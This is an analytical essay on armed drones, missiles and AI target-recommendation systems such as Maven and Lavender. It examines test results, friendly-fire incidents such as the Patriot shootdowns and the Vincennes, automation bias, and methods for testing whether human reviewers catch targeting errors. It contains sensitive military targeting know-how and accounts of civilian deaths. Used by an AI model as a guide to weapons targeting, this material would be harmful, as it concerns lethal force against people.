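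The CIA also wanted to know whether the Hellfire, which was designed to destroy tanks, could kill bin Laden inside his house, so it paid for an adobe building on the test range. The missile punched through the wall and burrowed into the ground, and anyone who wasn't very close to the explosion would probably have survived. It had worked as designed but failed the test for its new purpose, so the team began asking Army experts how to modify the warhead.

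On 4 September 2001 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told senior officials that the armed Predator wasn't quite ready. Ten days later, after the attacks of 11 September, three of the drones were in Uzbekistan. One fired its first missile in combat on 7 October. The drone itself had probably changed little in that month compared with the demand for it.

### What the Predator did by itself

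The Predator's automation was for flying. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft could follow a preprogrammed route while its controller left the seat. A person still had to fly the takeoff and landing, and could take over at any time to redirect it.

People did the targeting. Before the first shot, a crew in a car park at CIA headquarters in Virginia followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar from his home to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, ordered the strike. The crew guided the missile by keeping a laser beam on the target. Whittle reports that the missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, who US officials assumed were Omar's bodyguards.

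Giving the Predator a missile made it deadlier but no more autonomous, so its early strikes provide almost no evidence about whether software can choose targets.

### The test that the Predator failed

DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) called the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable", based on a trial in October 2000. The office had sent Congress its full report on the trial in September 2001, weeks before the first strike.

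The Air Force required a Predator unit to keep a drone over a target 400 nautical miles away 75% of the time. DOT&E estimated that the unit could manage 60%, and only by using a handover procedure so confusing that a commander banned it shortly after the trial. The drones needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average but had to fly for at least 20. They couldn't operate in rain, and their errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size.

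The Air Force's testers saw the same faults and called the system effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties". The disagreement was mostly about what standard to judge the drone by. DOT&E measured it against its written requirements, while crews in the field had learned to avoid bad weather and work around the other faults. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a general who read the report and called it "very interesting, because it's working well with us".

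Both views could be right, because a system can fail to meet its full specification and still be useful in a narrower range of tasks and conditions. The location errors, for example, mattered a lot when a crew passed coordinates to another aircraft, but much less when the crew kept its own laser on the target. Bad weather was harder to avoid. At least three Predators crashed in the first months of the Afghan campaign, two of them because ice formed on their wings.

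The trial covered only the surveillance version. The Air Force described the Hellfire flights as experimental and gave no results from them to DOT&E, the independent testing office, which therefore had no basis for judging the armed version before it was used in combat. The lack of an independent assessment is a much bigger gap in the staged model than the failed trial.

By 2004 an Air Force fact sheet, *RQ-/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, listed attack and armed reconnaissance as the armed version's primary mission. The Air Force also bought a larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. After a trial that ended in 2009, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) judged the MQ-9 effective in its "killer" role but did not assess its "hunter" role, mainly because the systems for it were immature.

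### The robots that never fired

SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot about three feet high with a machine gun on top. *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times article, reported that it fired only when an operator identified a target on video and pressed a button. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, and there is no account of them firing at anyone.

Accounts differ on why the Army grounded its armed robots in Iraq. Popular Mechanics' *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008) quotes Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground equipment, as saying that, as he understood it, "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". He said the robots had never fired when they weren't supposed to. The magazine reported that the Army pulled them off the battlefield almost immediately. According to Gizmodo, the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story "an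 urban legend" and said the robots were still in Iraq.

According to a more believable account in the trade press, the robots stayed in Iraq but hardly moved. *Gun-toting robots* describes orders to keep them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and lists "involuntary movements" among the reasons. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller told National Defense that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about safety, and asked why a mobile weapon that can't move shouldn't just be put on a tripod.

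Quinn also described the Army as having no agreed tactics for armed robots and being unable to develop any until it had enough robots to train with, a problem that affects any new weapon. The Army wanted 80 more robots but never bought them.

A stray movement was also more frightening on SWORDS than on a Predator flying at 15,000 feet, because the robot's gun was at ground level among the soldiers it was supposed to protect. SWORDS was remotely controlled, so it didn't fail to advance because of software choosing targets.

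### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine took a similar idea much further. Small aerial drones made the last few miles to the front extremely dangerous, so units used tracked and wheeled robots to deliver ammunition and food and bring back the wounded. Some units then mounted machine guns or grenade launchers on the robots.

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with only ground robots and aerial drones. In July 2025 the Third Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry present. Both units benefit from a reputation for advanced technology, so their claims need independent confirmation. Even if the claims are accurate, two successes are weak evidence of how often such attacks fail.

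Operators generally drive these robots by radio and decide when to fire. Some of Ukraine's aerial attack drones, by contrast, can guide themselves during the final approach. The supply runs gave units experience with batteries, mud and jamming, but no practice in distinguishing Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones.

Ukrainian units have also used armed robots to hold defensive positions. A gun on a tripod, which Quinn thought could do roughly the same job, needs a soldier nearby to aim and fire it, and Ukraine wants to keep soldiers away from Russian drones.

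### A strike drone's successor becomes a tanker

In July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental jet drone, landed on the aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush*. Software flew the approach while people on the ship supervised. On a later approach that day, the drone detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and diverted to an airfield. In 2015 it refueled from a tanker in flight.

The X-47B had room for bombs but never dropped any. The Navy planned to follow it with an operational drone, and spent years arguing with Congress and the Pentagon about whether that drone should mainly attack defended targets or conduct surveillance. In 2016 the Pentagon chose instead to develop a tanker that would refuel other aircraft. Boeing won the contract for the tanker, called the MQ-25, in 2018.

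The Navy needed a tanker because it was using its own fighters to refuel one another, which wore them out and left fewer for combat. A tanker was also cheaper and less risky than a stealthy bomber. Supporters of a strike drone suspected that naval aviators didn't want a rival to crewed fighters. That is plausible, but the other two reasons could explain the decision on their own.

The Navy's choice of a tanker fit the evidence, though no failed test had forced it. The X-47B had shown that software could fly an aircraft from a carrier, but not that it could find or attack anything.

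### A missile that needed an operator

Britain designed the Brimstone missile to destroy columns of Soviet-style tanks. A pilot could fire it towards an area, and its radar would search for anything that looked like an armoured vehicle. Crews could limit where it searched, but didn't have to pick an individual vehicle. Used this way, it would probably count as an autonomous weapon under current US definitions.

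That design made little sense in Afghanistan. The Taliban had hardly any tanks, so an armoured vehicle there was likely to belong to NATO or the Afghan army. Targets were so rare that even a perfect detector of armoured vehicles would mostly have found the wrong ones.

The rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, also required a person to identify the target and keep control of the attack. Britain therefore added a laser seeker to the missile in 2008. The crew marked a particular vehicle with a laser, and the missile followed the laser spot and used its radar to help hit a moving target. The change reduced the missile's autonomy but made it useful against pickup trucks and motorcycles, which its original radar mode was not designed to recognise.

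Britain still used the older method during the 2011 war in Libya, when its aircraft fired radar-guided Brimstones at a group of armoured vehicles in the desert. Conditions there were much closer to those the missile was originally designed for.

### The missile that might hit the wrong ship

The US Navy introduced an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile in the 1980s. Nobody could redirect the missile after launch. It flew to the area where a crew expected an enemy ship, searched with its own radar and attacked what it found.

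The missile's long range made this risky. At about 480 knots, it took 31 minutes to fly 250 nautical miles. A ship moving at 30 knots could travel almost 16 nautical miles in any direction in that time. The missile might therefore have to search a circle 31 nautical miles across, and a merchant ship could easily be inside it. The radar could detect a large ship but couldn't reliably identify whose it was.

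The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s, partly because of the danger to other ships and partly because the Soviet fleet was gone. The Navy also had more use for Tomahawks that could hit targets on land.

It kept the Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with a similar seeker. At the same speed and a range of 70 nautical miles, the area where the target could be is about a thirteenth as large. The seeker was no better at recognising ships, but the smaller area gave it far less opportunity to find the wrong one.

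### Why some advanced and others retreated

| Case | What changed | Main cause | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | A camera drone gained missiles | Battlefield demand | Institutional preference: a powerful general wanted it |
| SWORDS | An armed robot stayed in fixed positions | Fear of an accident | No agreed tactics; no further purchases |
| Ukraine's ground robots | Supply robots gained guns | Battlefield demand | Need to protect scarce infantry |
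| X-47B and MQ-25 | A tanker took the place of a strike aircraft | Budget and the need for refuelling | Possibly institutional preference |
| Brimstone | A crew had to mark each target | Rules of engagement | Few enemy tanks |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | The Navy withdrew it | Risk of hitting the wrong ship | Loss of its main enemy; demand for land-attack missiles |

The table doesn't list test results as a main cause. They influenced how engineers built the armed Predator, but the military used the drone in the war despite DOT&E's negative verdict. The X-47B landed successfully, yet its successor wasn't given a combat role.

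A better predictor in these six cases is whether commanders had an acceptable alternative. The Army could send a soldier instead of SWORDS. The Navy had crewed fighters for strikes and the Harpoon for attacking ships, and British pilots could use a laser. By contrast, submarines had been too slow to catch bin Laden, and the alternative to a Ukrainian supply robot was often a soldier on a road full of drones.

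If that explanation is right, a military may bring back an abandoned type of weapon when the alternative is no longer good enough. The US Navy has since developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk because China's growing fleet has made long-range attacks on ships important again.

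## AI that recommends targets, and the human check on it

Software can become part of an attack without being connected to a weapon. Project Maven began in 2017 by labelling drone video, and by 2026 US commanders were using it to help choose thousands of targets in Iran. The main protection against a wrong label is then the person who approves the target, so the risk depends heavily on how often that person catches mistakes.

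### From video labels to strikes

The Pentagon started Maven because its drones filmed more than analysts could watch. The first software picked out objects such as vehicles, and analysts decided what the objects meant. Google helped with the technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

From 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers passed objects that the software had found to artillery and aircraft as targets. Developers kept improving the models, but the bigger change was that soldiers now used the output to direct fire, so a mislabeled object could be shelled.

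Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven was also used in real operations, including the Kabul airlift in 2021 and the supply of target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. According to ARI, a US advocacy group, Maven's image recogniser had been trained on data gathered during the war in Afghanistan and was of little use when analysts tried to monitor refugees fleeing the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. This was a clear case of distribution shift, and luckily it was discovered in work that did not involve choosing targets.

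In February 2024 Bloomberg published a rare comparison between Maven and human analysts. Soldiers in the corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. These figures don't measure false alarms, which matter more for the people who might be bombed.

A recogniser that is less accurate than a person can still be useful to an army because it can look at more pictures. Suppose 1,000 pictures each show one tank, and analysts have time to look at 100 of them. At 84% accuracy, they find 84 tanks. The software looks at all 1,000 pictures and, at 60% accuracy, finds 600. People still have to check what it found, which takes up some of the time saved.

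The same month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, where the US had attacked more than 85 targets in one night. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes this as the US military's first public statement of this kind about individual strikes. Again, the output was being used in a new way, with no published result on its accuracy. Moore told Bloomberg that a person checked every step that involved AI. She also said that in an exercise where software recommended the order of attack and the weapons, it frequently did worse than people.

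The Maven Smart System, the software platform that Palantir built for the programme, now makes such recommendations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map on which AI puts yellow boxes around possible targets. A user selects one, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. Maven's early programs only helped to gather and analyse information, but the newer platform also helps users choose an action and carry it out.

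The most impressive result from the exercises was that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. CSIS also says the system can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, but gives no error rate to support this. If each person handles 100 times as many targets, the number of mistakes each person lets through could rise in proportion.

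### Maven in the Iran war

Officials have confirmed that Maven played a large part in the air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had credited Maven at a conference with helping to strike those targets. Another official at the conference said that Maven's users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000.

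Palantir says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Reuters also reported that in a letter of 9 March, nine days into the war, the deputy secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how well Maven was performing in the war, according to NDTV's *Detection To Destruction*.

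The head of the agency that ran much of Maven said in March that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If a cell of 20 people reviewed them all, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The actual review time for targets in Iran is unknown. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, and far more than 20 people must have worked on them.

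On the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps didn't show that it had become a school.

Press accounts disagree about how much AI had to do with it:

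- Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human error.
- Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view.
- Investigators found that a note from an intelligence analyst had gone astray and that separate computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
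- Sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, though the alerts were built into the targeting platform. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays this account.
- Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI.

These accounts can be reconciled. An outdated record is a human failure, but the error is more likely to go unnoticed if software turns records into a target list faster than people can question them. A reviewer who checks the list against the same outdated record will find no discrepancy. Semafor similarly argues that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared old and new satellite photographs. If CNN's sources are right, the platform showed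 its users a warning, but they went ahead because they were in a hurry.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. In October 2026 it said the investigation was continuing, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Until the report is published, it is too early to say whether AI caused the strike.

Steven Feldstein, a former senior State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A reviewer can check every target perfectly without assessing whether the strikes are achieving anything.

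### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed allegations of a weak human check concern Israel's use of similar software in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* credits both with "high-precision targeting", but a precise strike can still hit the home of someone who was misidentified.

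Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. The wrongly marked people included police officers, civil defence workers and men who shared a name with a militant.

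The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking their sex would have caught few of these errors.

They also said that early in the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Army commanders set those limits, not software, but the limits made each wrong identification much more dangerous, because a strike on a misidentified man at home could kill his whole family and still fall within the rules.

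The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, officers assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike, and the military doesn't carry out strikes when that harm would be excessive.

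The two sides disagree mainly about what officers did in practice, and written procedures can't settle that. Six sources who described the same routine are hard to dismiss, but they were anonymous and the magazine published no review logs. The New York Times later gave some independent support to one part of the story by reporting an October 2023 order that let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike.

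The military has been more open about Gospel. It said in 2023 that the system recommends targets to an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. This is a poor goal for a safety check, because analysts who approve every recommendation would meet it.

### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads people to follow the machine's bad advice and to miss problems it didn't flag.

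An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) showed both effects. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

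Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested the effect in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or enemy. Some then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent they said the adviser was.

In the experiment, people who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern is worrying for Maven, which gained 50,000 users in eight months. The Marine Corps has since widened access to it, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). However, many of these users will never approve a strike, and the experiment's participants were members of the public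 who knew that nobody would die.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed participants images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave random advice. When it disagreed with the participants, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The experiment shows that people can fail to notice when advice is worthless, but the robot's advice was far worse than a real recogniser's, so the size of the drop can't be applied to Maven.

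Evidence from serving officers is thinner and mostly concerns attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at two US war colleges in 2023 and found that they did not automatically trust AI-enabled weapons. Their trust depended on factors such as how the military would use the technology and how much human oversight it had. This is mildly reassuring, but officers who express doubts in a questionnaire may still approve a target without properly checking it when they are tired and have dozens more to review.

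Time pressure probably makes the bias worse. ARI cites research that supports this, along with the example of Patriot missile crews who had seconds to react in 2003. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. ARI admits that five seconds is a bare minimum, and part of its evidence comes from a study of how quickly drivers in automated cars become aware of the traffic around them. Working out whether a building is still a barracks takes much longer than five seconds, yet the 20-second checks described in Gaza would meet ARI's proposed requirement.

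### How to test the human check

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, or 50 wrong targets and 45 right ones. They approve the other 905, of which 50, or about 5.5%, are wrong.

The general formula for the share of approved targets that are wrong is:

w = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Here *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject, and *f* is the share of right proposals that they reject. In the example, *e* is 0.1, *d* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05.

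A commander who knew that 10% of proposals were wrong, and saw reviewers reject 9.5%, might think they were catching nearly every mistake. But reviewers who rejected 95 proposals at random would have the same rejection rate:

| Reviewers | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
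| Reject 95 at random | about 10 | about 85 | 905 | about 90 |
| Reject half the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones | 50 | 45 | 905 | 50 |

So the rejection rate means little unless testers know which proposals were wrong. They can find out by adding seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong proposals, such as a school that an old map shows as a barracks. If reviewers reject all 29 of 29 seeded errors, testers can be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than 1 in 10 errors of that kind. If reviewers reject 50 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

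The seeded errors have to resemble the mistakes that matter. Reviewers might easily spot a cow labelled as a tank but still approve every building that old intelligence wrongly lists as a barracks. Testers should therefore report results separately for recognition errors, old intelligence and civilians who have moved into the area. They should also record whether reviewers opened any source besides the evidence the software provided.

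Testers also need to measure the time per decision and repeat the test at the pace of a real campaign. The catch rate for ten proposals in an afternoon is weak evidence of the rate for 500 in a night. A second group should review the same cases without seeing the software's recommendations. If that group makes fewer mistakes, the software is making its users worse at the job.

Errors should also be about as rare in the test as they are in use, because people get worse at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked participants to find certain objects in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. A better recogniser could therefore make its reviewers less alert. Suppose an update cuts wrong proposals from 100 in 1,000 to 10, and the reviewers' catch rate drops from 50% to 20%.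 They would now approve eight wrong targets instead of 50, but anyone who assumed the old catch rate would expect only five.

Testing can continue after a system enters service. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake gun into the image of a real bag, then show the screener whether they spotted it. A targeting system could test its operators the same way with false targets, as long as the software removed each one immediately after the operator's decision. Otherwise, a false target that an operator approved by mistake could lead to a real strike.

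It is not technically difficult to measure how long reviewers spend on each decision, how often they reject a recommendation, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The Pentagon's testing frameworks already call for tests of the people who use an AI system, yet no armed force appears to publish any of these figures for a targeting system. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which mistakes reviewers tend to miss could try to cause them. An overall catch rate would reveal much less, and legislators could at least see it in private.

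Testers also need an accurate description of what the system does. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit for Congress, described Maven as a tool that detects objects in imagery and directs analysts to unusual activity, which is close to what it did in 2017. A test based on this description could measure object detection very well but leave out the person who clicks on the yellow box and orders the strike.

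## Defensive weapons that fire under supervision

With targeting software like Maven, a person must approve a target before anyone acts on it, but some missile defences fire unless a person stops them. Navies and armies accepted this decades before the current wave of AI, mostly because they had so little time to respond to an incoming missile.

A missile that skims the waves comes over a ship's radar horizon roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, somewhat below the speed of sound, it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 800 metres per second it arrives in 31. In that time somebody has to notice it, work out what it is, choose a weapon and fire, perhaps more than once.

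Missiles are also fairly easy for software to recognise, because hardly anything else flies at 800 metres per second just above the sea, and no airliner follows the arc of a ballistic missile. Over open water, a shot at the wrong thing usually hits nobody. The Pentagon exempts many such defences from its senior review of autonomous weapons, as long as an operator supervises them.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

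Phalanx, a warship's last line of defence, is a six-barrelled gun with its own two radars. One radar searches for approaching objects, and the computer checks whether their speed and heading make them a threat. The other radar tracks both the target and the stream of bullets, so the computer can measure the gap between them and correct its aim. In manual mode an operator gives the order to fire. In automatic mode the crew decides when to switch the gun on and can stop it, but the computer selects targets and fires without a further order.

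Phalanx can't ask an aircraft which side it is on. In 1991 the Phalanx on a US frigate locked on to a cloud of decoy foil from the battleship *Missouri*, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the US aircraft that was towing its practice target. (The crew ejected safely.)

Aegis and Patriot fire guided missiles at much longer ranges. Aegis is a ship's whole air defence system. Patriot is the Army's equivalent on land. A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS. Both systems can send a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

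Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared how much each system can do alone:

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an object | The crew does it, or switches on rules that do it | The crew does it, or the software does |
| Pick out threats | The software flags them, and the crew fires | In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks them, and the crew fires |
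| Fire | The software fires at anything that meets preset limits, unless the crew stops it | In automatic mode, the same |

The last row describes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working on the Patriot system. An engineer told him that the firing logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot works much lower, among airliners and allied jets, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

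That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that were too fast for a person to handle the response step by step. Patriot's apparent success persuaded the Army to trust the automatic mode, although how many Scuds it stopped is disputed. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this reliance, but it had no effect.

### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to a base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. The crew fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.

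US Central Command blamed the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, five of them about Patriot and how the Army used it.

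Patriot's programmers based its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, not on the ones Iraq was thought to have. The criteria were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

The IFF query failed, and both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had problems. The Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked it before take-off, but no procedure required a check in the air. The Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Loading them might not have saved this Tornado, because a power failure could have stopped both signals, but the inquiry counted the missing codes as a factor.

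The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of which aircraft were flying where. The inquiry describes the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning only that it was working without its headquarters.

The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better because it had the flight recorder and witness statements. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

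### The American F/A-18

Commanders responded to the first shootdown by improvising a safeguard. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again before firing.

On 2 April, interference between radars made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on Patriot's screens. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the officer only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found nothing, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

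Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account. In the summary, two batteries and the command post each mistook the jet for a missile, and the command post then ordered two interceptors launched. Hawley's account explains more, because the summary includes no reason for the operators' mistake. But he wasn't there, and the full investigation would be better evidence than either.

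According to the summary, each report increased confidence in the others. Two batteries with the same type of radar and software can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Butler and Finelli described the same problem in separately written programs that fail together.

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target. That description fits the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew chose to fire, better than the F/A-18 shootdown. If the Tornado was shot down in that mode, requiring approval for each shot made little difference, because the crew accepted what the screen showed.

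Afterwards, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so this effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Tests that could have found the faults

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi missiles during the war, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per engagement. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. To show in advance, with 95% confidence, that the shootdown rate was lower than this, testers would have needed about 61,400 friendly flights without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the whole war.

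No test programme could afford that. But the individual faults were much more ordinary, and cheaper tests could probably have exposed most of them:

| Fault | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| A landing jet matched the description of a missile | Run recordings of friendly flights, including descents, through the software |
| The Tornado's IFF lost power without a warning | Cut the power on the ground and watch the warning light |
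| The battery lacked codes and communications | Rehearse with only the equipment that has arrived |
| Radar interference created a false missile | Run several Patriot radars close together |
| Crews trusted false alarms | Put false alarms into simulated battles |
| Making a launcher ready caused it to fire | Rehearse the new procedure before using it |

The last test would have taken an afternoon, though that time is harder to spare during a war. Interference is the least certain entry because it may have depended on the batteries' exact positions.

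The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted IFF had already performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Hawley's 2007 report, a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. The developers didn't fully correct the problem, and the crews' training didn't cover it. No test had checked whether operators could catch the errors, though everyone assumed they would.

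They were poorly prepared to do so. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley quotes the Army's own inquiry, which called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard.

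The Army later wrote new software, changed the training and tried a larger command post. In tests of these changes, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, in circumstances like those of 2003. Hawley says these results were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. This is worse than missing an unknown fault, because three people had already died and the Army knew what to look for.

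### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew of the Vincennes believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter. The Navy's investigation found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on its altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The captain ordered two missiles fired when the airliner was nine miles away.

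Crew members also reported an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a secondary account, describes data tapes that show only the airliner's civilian signal. One plausible explanation is that an operator left the IFF query pointed at the airport, where an F-14 on the ground answered it. The crew of a nearby US ship, the *Sides*, had judged the aircraft non-hostile and shifted their attention elsewhere seconds before the launch.

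Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but press accounts of the Navy's findings support only the narrower claim that the system's measurements were correct. The crew was responsible for interpreting them.

Aegis didn't make it easy to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens showed its position but not its height, so somebody had to compare successive altitudes on a small display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that after the investigation, the defense secretary promised to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests. A simulated attack in which a tired crew had to track a climbing airliner from accurate data might have revealed the problem, which a test of the radar alone would have missed.

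The Patriot crews trusted incorrect output from their system, while the *Vincennes* crew misread output that was mostly correct. A person made the final decision to fire on the *Vincennes*, so a rule requiring this would not have prevented that mistake.

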